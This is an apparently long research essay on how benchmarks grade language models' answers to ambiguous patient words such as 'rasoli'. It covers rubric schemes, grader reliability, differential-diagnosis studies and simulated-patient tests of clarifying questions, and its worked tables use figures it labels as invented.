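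Repeatedly asking a model for a different answer does not reliably produce a fuller list. Le Bronnec and Yokota showed models their earlier lists of diagnoses and asked for another, substantively different one. Compared with the same number of independent attempts, this lowered coverage of the reference diagnoses in seven of eight set-ups, by an average of 8 per cent across all eight.

### Precision and dangerous omissions

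Besides coverage, a grader needs precision, to detect padding, and some way to take account of dangerous omissions.

Wu and colleagues weighted errors by how dangerous they were. For each case, three doctors rated possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less meant that a doctor should not. Errors on actions rated at either end of the scale were the most serious. Mild, moderate and severe errors counted in the ratio 1:8:24.

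Suppose a grader gives ectopic pregnancy a weight of 24 and the other three meanings of "rasoli" a weight of 1 each. The answer "fibroid, cyst, polyp" then earns 3 of 27 points (11 per cent), while "fibroid, ectopic pregnancy" earns 25 (93 per cent). Under plain coverage, the first answer scores higher, with 75 per cent against 50. But with the weights, an answer that named only ectopic pregnancy would score 89 per cent, although most women who say "rasoli" mean something else. The 24:1 ratio is also somewhat arbitrary, as Wu and colleagues chose it for producing stable rankings of the systems. It is therefore better to report plain coverage and precision, and to count dangerous omissions separately.

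In Wu and colleagues' results, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. By comparison, doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. These figures reflect doctors' ratings of written advice, not injuries to patients. The share of omissions may also be too high, because the automatic grader often treated advice as missing when the system had only implied it. The cases concern what a doctor should do next and do not directly test the handling of ambiguous words, but the results suggest that a test which checks only for wrong statements would miss most of the severe errors.

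*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission separately, on a scale from 0 to 4, and reports the score for each scenario. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on one scenario about harm reduction, where Anthropic's Opus scored 1, but GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several others. Averaging its scores would hide the 4. Most scores come from a single answer, however, so any one of them could be a fluke.

### Compensatory and conjunctive rubrics

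In a compensatory rubric, points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. In a conjunctive rubric, an answer must reach a minimum or meet particular criteria before it earns any credit.

HealthBench's scoring is compensatory. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClinConsensus* that it adds points for desirable content, subtracts points for undesirable content and sets no minimum. Yang and colleagues' system works similarly, averaging results over the criteria it has selected. Under either scheme, clear and polite writing could make up for a missing warning.

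Zheng and colleagues' own test, ClinConsensus, has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. An answer must meet at least ten criteria to score above zero. An answer that meets s criteria scores max(0, s − 9) / 21, so meeting ten gives 4.8 per cent, 15 gives 28.6 per cent and all 30 gives 100 per cent.

The researchers set the minimum at ten because doctors' answers to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.19 criteria, as judged by other doctors. The median was nine, so at least half of these answers would have scored zero. The minimum therefore roughly reflects how much doctors write down, not the least that a safe answer must contain.

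On average, the 11 models in the study met between 39.6 and 52.1 per cent of the criteria, but they scored only 17.8 to 32.9 per cent under the threshold rule. Zheng and colleagues take this gap as a sign that many answers collect scattered points without covering enough. However, the formula would produce a large gap even if no answer fell below the minimum. GPT-5.2 met an average of 52.1 per cent of the criteria, or 15.6 out of 30. If it had met that many in every case, it would have scored 31.6 per cent, close to its actual score of 32.9 per cent. The threshold rule did not change the ranking of the 11 models.

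The answers met 60.2 per cent of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8 per cent of those on the clinical content of the case. An answer could pass on general criteria alone in about half of the cases, but only about 1 per cent of the passing answers did so.

An answer can meet the minimum number of criteria and still omit the most important one. All 30 criteria in ClinConsensus count equally, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in severity. If an answer about "rasoli" has to mention ectopic pregnancy, the rubric must make that criterion compulsory.

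### A rubric for "rasoli"

Suppose a woman writes, "I have a rasoli, what should I do?" The weights in the rubric below are invented, as are the three answers that show how it works.

The first answer kindly tells her that she has a fibroid, explains in plain words what that is, and advises her to see a gynaecologist. The second reads, in full, "Fibroid, ovarian cyst, polyp or ectopic pregnancy." The third explains politely and in plain words that she could have a fibroid, a cyst or a pregnancy outside the womb, and that a pregnancy test and an ultrasound scan would help show which. It tells her to go to hospital today if she might be pregnant and has pain, bleeding or faintness, and otherwise to make an appointment.

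| Criterion | Points available | Fibroid only | Four conditions, no guidance | Short list with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a fibroid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a cyst | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a polyp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names ectopic pregnancy | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a finding or test that separates the conditions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists symptoms that need care today | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
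| Explains in plain words | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Is kind and respectful | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises an appointment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 7 | 7 | 19 |

The next table compares five ways to score these answers. The minimum-count scheme uses ClinConsensus's formula with a minimum of three criteria out of nine, the same proportion as ten out of 30. The compulsory scheme gives zero to any answer that omits ectopic pregnancy or the symptoms that need care today.

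| Scheme | Fibroid only | Four conditions, no guidance | Short list with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Compensatory | 35% | 35% | 95% |
| Minimum count | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| Compulsory criteria | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The compensatory scheme gives the first answer as many points for its kindness, plain language and advice to make an appointment as it would for the three conditions the answer leaves out. The minimum count also fails to separate the first two answers, because it measures only how many criteria an answer meets, and each meets four.

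The first two answers both score zero under the compulsory criteria, which is reasonable because neither tells the woman when she needs urgent care. But the zeros hide that the second answer at least names the dangerous condition. A grader could avoid this by reporting which compulsory criteria each answer meets next to its total score. The first answer meets neither, the second meets one and the third meets both.

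Negative points can bring a compensatory rubric close to the same result. If an answer lost ten points for naming a harmless condition but no urgent one, the first answer's total would fall from 7 to −3.

The third answer has lower coverage than the second because it leaves out polyps. It is still much more useful, since the scan it recommends could reveal a polyp. If coverage were the only score, the bare list of four conditions would rank first.

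### Evidence from differential diagnosis

Most of the evidence on whether models give complete lists comes from differential diagnosis, where the list contains possible causes of an illness, not meanings of a word. The models in these studies are usually given a detailed case, while a patient who writes "rasoli" may provide only one sentence. A model could therefore do well at one task and badly at the other.

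Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions followed each case from the first list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) to treatment, and models had to select every answer that applied. Medical students scored the responses, giving full credit only if a model included every correct option and no incorrect one. Failure rates were highest for differential diagnosis, often above 80 per cent, and lowest for the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" while doctors keep several possibilities open.

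The failure rates do not establish that the models settle on an answer too early. A model fails if it finds five of six correct diagnoses, but it also fails if it finds all six and adds a wrong one, which is the opposite of settling too early. Many of the failed lists were also probably close to correct. The models' overall accuracy was between 81 and 90 per cent, and in the researchers' regression analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

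Rao and colleagues left the models' optional reasoning settings off, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and the other top models they tested. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Marc Succi, one of the researchers, describes the weakness more cautiously, saying that the models were often much better at the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open.

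The researchers plotted each model's accuracy in five categories on a five-sided chart and used the area of the resulting shape as its score, so that strong final diagnoses would not hide weak lists of possible diagnoses. This area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. A model with perfect accuracy in four categories and none in differential diagnosis would score 60 per cent, whereas its simple average would be 80 per cent. But the new score ranked the 21 models almost exactly as overall accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.98.

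Some doctors are more positive about models' lists. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, recommends using models to create and rank differential diagnoses, especially when a doctor feels stuck. This is compatible with Rao and colleagues' results, because an incomplete list can still contain a condition the doctor has overlooked. However, a patient who relies on the model alone has no diagnoses of her own to add to the list.

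Le Bronnec and Yokota's test on 302 published cases shows that the most precise lists do not always give the best coverage. They ran four models with reasoning on or off and at three levels of randomness, making 24 set-ups. None of the five most precise set-ups was among the five with the best coverage after five attempts. In the most precise set-up, a version of GLM-4.7 with reasoning on, 27 per cent of the model's diagnoses were in the reference list, but it found only 29 per cent of that list. A version of Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning off had a precision of 20 per cent and found 36 per cent of the list.

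Turning reasoning on made the lists more precise in all 12 comparisons but lowered coverage after five attempts in nine of them. Patients normally see one reply, so the lower five-attempt coverage does not mean reasoning is bad for them. The set-up with the best coverage after a single attempt, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had reasoning on.

Coverage after one attempt averaged only about 20 per cent, partly because each list was limited to seven diagnoses and half of the cases had eight or more reference concepts. The models also got no credit for plausible diagnoses missing from the doctors' reference lists.

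Models can also rank differently when they list possible diagnoses than when they give a final one. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the two tasks separately. On its English cases, GPT-4o-mini did far better than GPT-5-mini on final diagnosis (93 to 58), but GPT-5-mini did slightly better on differential diagnosis (62 to 59). The two tasks use different scales, so scores can be compared fairly only between models on the same task.

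### How reliably graders apply a rubric

Even doctors often disagree about whether an answer matches the key. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy…* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which two scorers agreed on only 66 per cent of scores across 80 published cases. Near misses are one reason. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a pregnancy-related heart attack, and GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart around the time of birth. Both are heart complications of pregnancy, so a lenient scorer might give some credit and a strict one none.

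Reese and colleagues reduce the need for such judgements by using software to convert each diagnosis into an entry in Mondo, a standard catalogue of diseases. This worked for 94 per cent of the diagnoses. They also accept a broader entry that includes the correct disease, which is fair for genetic subtypes when the model has no genetic results. The same rule would be a mistake for "rasoli", because "a growth in the womb" covers both fibroids and polyps and could earn credit for each without helping the patient tell them apart.

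Language models used as graders may fail to recognise correct answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* compares GPT-4's marking of 1,176 lists with that of physicians. The two agreed on 82 per cent. GPT-4 missed the final diagnosis in 189 of the 825 lists where physicians had found it (23 per cent), but accepted only 21 of the 351 lists that physicians had rejected (6 per cent). A grader could miss a correct diagnosis by not recognising a synonym such as "leiomyoma". For the Lahore phrases, the key should therefore include each meaning's names in English, Urdu script and Roman Urdu.

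More recent graders can agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. Wu and colleagues used one Gemini model to match each answer to the rubric and another to check the result. This grader's agreement with doctors had a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.78 among the doctors.

A grader that usually agrees with doctors can still be stricter than they are. When GPT-5.1 and two groups of doctors marked the same answers for ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9 per cent of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0 and 54.3 per cent for the doctors. Zheng and colleagues used doctors' marking to set the minimum of ten criteria, but then applied it mainly with GPT-5.1. If the ratio held for a typical answer, one that doctors credited with ten criteria would get about seven from GPT-5.1 and score zero.

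Such errors are more serious when criteria are compulsory. Suppose a grader overlooks 10 per cent of the criteria that answers have met, and its errors are independent. With two compulsory criteria, it would wrongly fail 19 per cent of good answers (1 − 0.9²). With GPT-4's miss rate of 23 per cent, it would wrongly fail 41 per cent. In the compensatory version of the "rasoli" rubric, overlooking one of these criteria would lower the score by four points out of 20. A clinician should therefore check every answer that a model grader fails on a compulsory criterion.

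Coverage may be easier to grade consistently than precision. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had two experts check AI-written summaries of medical evidence fact by fact. The experts agreed on 83 per cent of judgements about coverage (whether a summary included a given fact), but on only 69 per cent of judgements about precision (whether the evidence supported a statement in the summary). A model grader agreed with them about equally often, at 85 and 70 per cent. A grader checking coverage looks for facts listed in the key, whereas one checking precision has to judge whatever the model wrote. A list of optional meanings, such as cancer for "rasoli", would settle some of these precision judgements in advance.

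The answer key should also specify whether hinting at a meaning is enough. In Zheng and colleagues' study, doctors often disagreed about answers that were broadly sensible but left emergency signs or follow-up plans implicit. An answer that recommends a pregnancy test for a rasoli may imply an ectopic pregnancy to a gynaecologist, but the patient may not know why she needs the test. A rubric for answers to patients should therefore require the answer to give the reason.

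### Long lists and alarmed patients

A test that rewards coverage could encourage models to list every condition they can think of, because adding conditions to a list cannot lower its coverage. When different models are compared, though, the longer list does not always contain the right diagnosis. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases*, GPT-3.5 listed an average of 30 diagnoses per case over four attempts and GPT-4 about 15, yet GPT-3.5 included the correct one in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 68 per cent. GPT-4 is also the stronger model, so its higher coverage may not be due to its shorter lists.

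A precision penalty lowers the score of a padded answer. An answer that gives the four meanings of "rasoli" and eight conditions that do not belong in the key has a coverage of 100 per cent but a precision of 33 per cent. Its F1, which combines the two, is 50 per cent. The short list in the worked example has a coverage of 75 per cent, a precision of 100 per cent and an F1 of 86 per cent.

Researchers can also limit length directly. Le Bronnec and Yokota limited answers to seven diagnoses, and Wu and colleagues limited them to 200 words. So far, length seems to have had little effect on rankings. When Wu and colleagues penalised answers longer than the experts' longest reference answer, the order of the systems barely changed. In ClinConsensus, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.06, rising to 0.21 after the researchers controlled for the model and the case, so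 longer answers scored slightly higher. The effect could grow if developers trained models on coverage scores, so a limit is still worthwhile.

Alarm is a more serious concern, because even a short and accurate list can frighten a patient. A woman with a small fibroid does not benefit from worrying about an ectopic pregnancy. Under Zheng and colleagues' general criteria, an answer should start with warning symptoms if the patient might reasonably need urgent care, but should not overemphasise severe disease when the symptoms are benign.

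Conditional advice can satisfy both criteria. "Go to hospital today if you might be pregnant and have pain or bleeding" gives a woman with an ectopic pregnancy the instruction she needs, and a woman who cannot be pregnant can see that the warning does not apply to her. A clarifying question could serve the same purpose, but it needs to be graded differently.

Because the Lahore prompt has two output fields, researchers could grade the list and the reply separately. They would grade the list, which is written for a clinician, on coverage and precision. They would grade the reply to the patient on plain language, tone and urgent advice, and it could leave out harmless conditions that a scan would find anyway. The urgent advice has to be in the reply because the patient never sees the list.

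In a randomised study of 101 American physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those who consulted GPT-5.4 often left its appropriate recommendations out of their own plans. Patients might also overlook an urgent instruction in the middle of a long reply, so a rubric could require urgent instructions to come first.

Clinicians can judge whether a reply is medically sound but can only guess how much it will worry a patient. Researchers could show women at the hospital several versions of the "rasoli" reply and ask how worried each would make them and when they would seek care. A good version would lead women with warning signs to go to the hospital the same day without frightening the rest.

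## Testing whether a model asks what the patient means

A gynaecologist who hears "I have a rasoli" can ask whether the woman has had a scan and whether she might be pregnant. The models in the Lahore study did not ask such questions. A question alone would probably have earned no credit, because the researchers graded a single reply that had to contain a medical term. To find out whether a model asks useful clarifying questions, researchers need a test in which the patient can reply.

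### Why single-turn scores favour a guess

Suppose a model can reply only once and earns one point for the right meaning. A guess has some chance of earning the point and a question has none. With the invented shares from earlier sections, 60 per cent of women who say "rasoli" mean a fibroid, so the expected scores are:

| Scoring rule | Model answers "fibroid" | Model asks a question |
|---|---|---|
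| Single match | 1.00 | 0 |
| One hidden meaning per patient | 0.60 | 0 |
| One hidden meaning, two points off for a wrong answer | −0.20 | 0 |
| One hidden meaning, with a second turn after a question | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that the patient's reply leads the model to the right meaning 95 per cent of the time. Without a second turn or a penalty for wrong answers, even answering "polyp", which is right for one woman in ten, scores better than asking a question.

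Penalizing wrong answers discourages weak guesses. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, guessing has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is two-thirds for a two-point penalty. But a useful question, a useless question and a refusal to answer would all still score zero. A useful question can earn more only if the test continues after the model asks it.

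In their study of heart-procedure records, Matheson and colleagues told the models to decline when unsure, but the models declined only 1 per cent of the time overall. They declined 4.9 per cent of the time on questions about when something happened, the category in which they were least accurate. The researchers suggest one explanation: a model graded against a single correct label learns to guess because guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. They did not study how the models had been trained, so this remains a hypothesis. *When and What to Ask* (2026), which introduces a test of clarifying questions called AskBench, makes a related criticism of benchmarks that grade only the final answer, without measuring whether a question could have improved it.

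A simpler fix is to accept a clarifying question as a correct reply. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count a reply to an underspecified request as appropriate if it asks for clarification or gives several perspectives. For an ambiguous question, they also accept a reply that acknowledges the ambiguity and answers each reading. This removes the penalty for asking, but a generic question such as "Can you tell me more?" would pass as easily as a specific one about pregnancy.

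### When a question is worth its cost

Every question delays the advice, and some patients will not reply. A model should therefore ask only if the expected harm that the reply would avoid is greater than the cost of asking. In symbols, it should ask if

H(now) − H(after) > c

where H(now) is the expected harm of the best advice it could give immediately, H(after) is the expected harm of the best advice it could give once it had the reply, averaged over the possible replies, and c is the cost of asking.

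A woman writes that she has a rasoli and has missed a period. Under the invented shares, 600 of every 1,000 women who say "rasoli" have a fibroid, 250 have a cyst, 100 have a polyp and 50 have an ectopic pregnancy. Suppose that 5 per cent of those with a fibroid or polyp have missed a period, along with 10 per cent of those with a cyst and 80 per cent of those with an ectopic pregnancy. Then 100 of the women have missed a period: 30 with fibroids, 5 with polyps, 25 with cysts and 40 with ectopic pregnancies. The missed period therefore raises the chance of an ectopic pregnancy from 5 per cent to 40 per cent.

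Now suppose a missed ectopic pregnancy counts as 100 points of harm and an unnecessary same-day trip to hospital as 2. Confusing a fibroid with a cyst or polyp counts as 0, since a routine scan would correct the mistake. The model can ask about a positive pregnancy test, pain and bleeding. The replies correctly identify 90 per cent of ectopic pregnancies and wrongly suggest an ectopic pregnancy in 10 per cent of the other women. The table gives the expected harm per woman, before any penalty for asking.

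| What the model does | She mentions only the rasoli | She also mentions a missed period |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fibroid and advises a routine appointment | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| Asks, then sends her to hospital only if the reply suggests an ectopic pregnancy | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Sends her to hospital today without asking | 1.9 | 1.2 |

If the patient mentions only the rasoli, the model should ask what she means. Her reply lowers the expected harm from 1.9 to 0.7 points. Some women will never reply, and they will be no better off than if the model had assumed a fibroid. If a tenth of women don't reply, the expected harm rises by about 0.4 points, but asking is still worthwhile unless more than about 28 per cent don't reply.

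If she also mentions a missed period, asking is far safer than assuming a fibroid, but sending her to hospital at once is safer still. Among 100 such women, 58 would give a reassuring reply, and 4 of those 58 would have an ectopic pregnancy anyway. That 7 per cent risk outweighs the inconvenience of a trip. Since no reply should change the advice to go to hospital, the model should give that advice first. It can then ask questions to help her explain her symptoms to the staff.

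This conclusion depends on how burdensome an unnecessary trip is. For a poor woman who lives far from a hospital, one might count as 10 points. The average penalty per woman would then be 6.0 points for sending everyone with a missed period and 4.6 for asking first, so a question would be worth up to 1.4 points. Clinicians should settle these values with patients before deciding which behaviour a test should reward.

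The question that most reduces a model's uncertainty may not be the one that most reduces harm. Lee and colleagues estimate how much each ambiguous phrase contributes to a model's uncertainty about its answer. If a developer used a similar measure to choose questions about "rasoli", asking whether it was a fibroid would provide 0.97 bits of information (a fair coin toss provides one bit), and asking whether it was an ectopic pregnancy only 0.29. The model would ask about the fibroid first, although the other question does more to prevent a death. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) suggest that future systems weigh the information from a question against the cost and delay of getting it. For ambiguity in patients' words, the calculation would also need to include the harm each mistake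 could do.

### A test with a simulated patient

The following test uses a simulated patient, usually a second language model, who knows what she means but does not say so at first.

1. Clinicians choose a phrase from the answer key and write an opening message that leaves its meaning open, such as "I have a rasoli, what should I do?"
2. For each meaning, they write a hidden profile of a patient. It contains what she means, what she can report, such as the date of her last period, and what she does not know.
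3. The model receives only the opening message. A grader records whether it asks a question, gives advice or does both.
4. If the model asks, the simulated patient answers from her profile and reveals only what the question called for.
5. The exchange continues until the model gives its final advice or reaches a limit. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test of simulated consultations, allows one question per turn and at most 15 turns.
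6. The grader compares the model's final interpretation and advice with the hidden profile.
7. The researchers repeat the test with control messages whose meaning is already clear and count the needless questions.

AskBench uses a similar loop. One language model decides whether the tested model's response is a question or a final answer, plays the user, and grades the result. Earlier tests often graded only the wording or choice of a single question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) argues that this leaves out much of what an assistant has to do, including using the user's reply and deciding when to stop asking.

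In such a test, the patient must not volunteer the decisive fact. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that a fixed script reveals such facts whether or not the model asks for them. They therefore added conversations in which a simulated patient answered only the model's questions.

Researchers can check whether a model's question separates the meanings by putting it to all the hidden patients. If all four women with a rasoli are 30, asking "How old are you?" does not help. "When was your last period?" might get a different reply from the woman with an ectopic pregnancy. This check is more objective than asking a grader whether a question sounds useful, but it depends on realistic profiles.

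The next table shows why researchers need all four measurements. Three hypothetical models each receive 100 ambiguous messages and 100 clear ones. The example assumes that a model always reaches the right interpretation if it asks a question that separates the meanings. Otherwise it chooses the most common meaning, which is right 60 per cent of the time.

| Measurement | Never asks | Always asks "Can you tell me more?" | Asks selectively |
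|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous messages on which it asks | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Questions that separate the meanings | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| Right final interpretation, ambiguous messages | 60 | 68 | 90 |
| Needless questions, clear messages | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The model that always asks would rank first if researchers counted only questions. If they counted only correct interpretations across all 200 messages, the model that never asks could score 80 per cent by getting every clear message right.

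The clear messages should contain the same phrases as the ambiguous ones, but in sentences that show which meaning the patient intends. If the clear messages contained only ordinary words, a model could do well by asking what the patient meant whenever it saw an unusual word.

### Paired prompts

A model also needs to recognise when the patient has already made clear what a term means. Researchers can test this with pairs of messages that differ in only one detail, which changes the term's meaning.

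| Phrase | Detail in one version | Detail in the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Peedan (pains) | She is nine months pregnant: labour pains | Her period started today: period pain |
| Taanka (stitch) | She gave birth last week and it has come loose: a suture | It stops her getting pregnant and a nurse can take it out: a copper IUD |
| Baby ko sugar (baby has sugar) | She is seven months pregnant: diabetes in the mother | The baby was born yesterday and is trembling: low blood sugar |

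The model should earn credit only if it interprets both messages in a pair correctly. If it ignored the details and always chose the same meaning, it would get half of the individual messages right but none of the pairs. If it guessed at random between the two meanings, it would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

A third version without the detail would show whether the model asks when it needs to. The three versions would resemble the sets of three database requests that Xu and colleagues wrote, except that the model could ask a question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) provides a different kind of medical pair, made by having a language model rewrite clear questions from medical tests more vaguely, for example by removing essential clinical details. These pairs can show how a model handles missing information, but the two versions in each pair do not have different correct meanings.

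Clinicians should check that each detail settles the meaning. A missed period would be a poor detail to use for "rasoli", because in the worked example 60 per cent of the women who had missed one did not have an ectopic pregnancy.

### Results for recent models

Nobody appears to have published results from a test like this on patients' polysemous words. The closest medical studies mostly concern missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack information needed to answer them. For example, "What should I take for a headache?" is underspecified if the patient has not listed her other medicines. A model that reliably asks about medicines could still fail to notice that "I have a rasoli" is ambiguous.

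OpenAI's HealthBench includes context seeking among its seven themes, and according to Yang and colleagues, some of its criteria assess whether a model recognises missing information or asks for clarification. They report that leading models did worst on a different theme, health data tasks. HealthBench grades only the next reply in a conversation, so a model can get credit for a good question without showing whether it would use the answer. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) describes ClinicalInquiryBench, a test derived from HealthBench that focuses on follow-up questions and labels them by their importance for diagnosis.

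Outside medicine, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Hua and colleagues found a related problem with timing in health conversations. They wrote four cases that began with vague messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and became more worrying as the patient revealed more. In July 2026, they tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on these cases, with and without an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

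| Behaviour | No instruction | Instruction to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply to the vomiting patient asked about long-term illness or medicines | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Without the instruction, the models often asked questions and gave advice in the same message. With it, they asked questions first but did not always ask the most important one. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, which can cause a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Even with the instruction, only one model in three immediately asked anything that could have revealed this. The study's 12 results per condition come from only four cases, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

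Models ask far more when a test casts them as doctors in a full consultation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMedBench*, tested models from 12 families on 579 cases from medical journals and teaching materials. A Gemini model played the patient, and the model under test had to take a history, recommend care and keep records. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Questions per consultation | Consultations with acceptable clinical decisions | Consultations free of misleading or harmful medical claims |
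|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 13.5 | 30.2% | 99.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | 17.6 | 37.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 19.3 | 38.1% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 24.2 | 41.7% | 92% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (high) | 26.7 | 43.1% | 46% |

The labels in brackets are settings for how much reasoning the model does. Across the study, models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions but also more serious factual errors. Zhu and colleagues caution that this does not show the questions caused either result. Models that asked more also wrote longer replies, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

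These results suggest that current models can ask questions, but they do not show whether a model would ask what "rasoli" means. A model can ask 20 questions about a fibroid without considering whether the patient has one. If it has misinterpreted the word, such questions would raise the question count without correcting the mistake.

Abbasian and colleagues measured how much well-chosen questions could help language models diagnose patients. They built a program that chooses questions from a database of diseases and symptoms, then passes the patient's answers to a language model. On 1,034 artificial cases with some symptoms withheld, five models named the exact diagnosis 57.7 to 71.1 per cent of the time with the program's help, and at most 11.0 per cent without it. Asking the models to rephrase the patient's message first made little difference, because rephrasing cannot add symptoms the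 patient hasn't mentioned.

The size of that improvement is misleading. Three respiratory diagnoses accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, and a program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have been right 29 per cent of the time, more often than any model without help. The models were much better at identifying the broad type of illness, getting it right in 74.7 to 83.8 per cent of cases without help and about 90 per cent with it. Some of the improvement may also have come from the database rather than the questions. Still, the study is good evidence that missing facts can limit a diagnosis more than poor reasoning about the known facts does.

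### Whether MTDiag removes the ambiguity

In MTDiag, a collection of patient cases by Chouayfati and colleagues, the model sees only the patient's main complaint and must ask for the rest. However, the cases remove much of the ambiguity that a test of "rasoli" would need.

Software first links symptoms to UMLS concepts, and a language model then writes the patient's sentences to match those symptoms. During the conversation, a second model can choose only from these sentences, which keeps the simulated patient from inventing symptoms. This method also gives each sentence one known meaning, without recording what else a real patient might have meant by it. If the original record contained an ambiguous word, the software would already have chosen a meaning for it.

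The model under test does not see the concept linked to each sentence, so a sentence that is clear to the grader could still be ambiguous to the model. If the patient said "I feel dizzy", for example, the model would have to work out which sensation she meant. However, the method does not ensure that ambiguous sentences occur, and the prepared sentences might not include a suitable answer to a direct question such as "What do you mean by dizzy?"

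The proposed scores have a similar gap, since neither measures whether the model asked what a word meant. One gives credit for asking about symptoms associated with the correct disease, weighted by how often they occur. The other flags a model that commits to a diagnosis before asking about enough of the necessary symptoms, which could catch a hasty answer of "fibroid". Chouayfati and colleagues have left a systematic comparison of models to future work, so there are no results yet to show how much this gap matters.

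Researchers could adapt the format by giving several patients the same opening sentence but different hidden concepts. Four cases, one for each condition, could begin with "I have a rasoli". Researchers would also need to add urgent cases, because the hospital records in MTDiag exclude patients who arrived by ambulance, rated their pain above 8 out of 10 or needed immediate resuscitation. Some women with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy would fall into these groups.

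### Patients who cannot say which meaning they intend

A test with a hidden meaning assumes that the patient knows what she means and will say so if asked. Research on dizziness casts doubt on this. For *Imprecision in patient reports of dizziness symptom quality* (2007), researchers interviewed 872 people with current or past dizziness at two emergency departments. They asked about the type of dizziness in four ways: an open question, a list that allowed several choices, a choice of the single best description, and direct questions about particular sensations.

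When patients could choose several types, 62 per cent chose more than one, and 54 per cent left out at least one type they had mentioned in their own words. About six minutes after choosing the single best description, 52 per cent chose a different one. Among 218 patients who had not mentioned vertigo, spinning or motion in the first three formats, 70 per cent said yes when the interviewer asked directly about spinning or motion.

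The direct question may have reminded some patients of a real sensation and led others to agree with a suggestion. A woman who does not know what her rasoli is might also simply agree if a model asks, "Do you mean a fibroid?" Her "yes" could make the model more confident without making it more accurate. Wardrope and Reuber describe a longer-lasting effect, in which a clinician's interpretation shapes how the patient describes the problem to the next clinician. A woman who had accepted a chatbot's suggestion might tell her doctor that she has a fibroid and never mention "rasoli".

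The patients in the 2007 study described the duration and triggers of their dizziness much more clearly and consistently than the type of sensation. Newman-Toker, Guardabascio and colleagues (2007) argued in *Taking the History From a Dizzy Patient* that doctors should not begin with "What do you mean by dizzy?" *GRACE-3*, a guideline from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, now also favours questions about timing and triggers over questions about the type of sensation.

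A second reason for this advice is that the type of dizziness does not reliably predict its cause, according to *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* (Tarnutzer, Koohi and colleagues, 2025). Even a patient who described the type perfectly might therefore not help the doctor much. Vertigo, for example, predicted stroke about as well as other types of dizziness did. Short attacks triggered by a particular movement are a much better sign of a common and harmless inner-ear disorder. In a Swiss study the paper cites, a longer history that focused on timing and triggers helped resolve more than a third of unclear cases.

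Unlike "dizzy," "rasoli" usually refers to a physical growth that a scan can find, and the patient may be repeating what a doctor told her. But the advice applies to both words. A model can ask when her last period was, whether she has pain or bleeding, and what a doctor saw on a scan, instead of asking which condition she means. A grader should give full credit for such questions even if they never mention the ambiguous word.

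Some simulated patients should also be unsure what they feel. For "dizzy", a profile could include several sensations, as Kaski and colleagues describe, or none that the patient can name. The model should then conclude that the type of dizziness is unclear, and it could still earn full credit for sound advice based on timing and triggers.

### Clear answers and urgent cases

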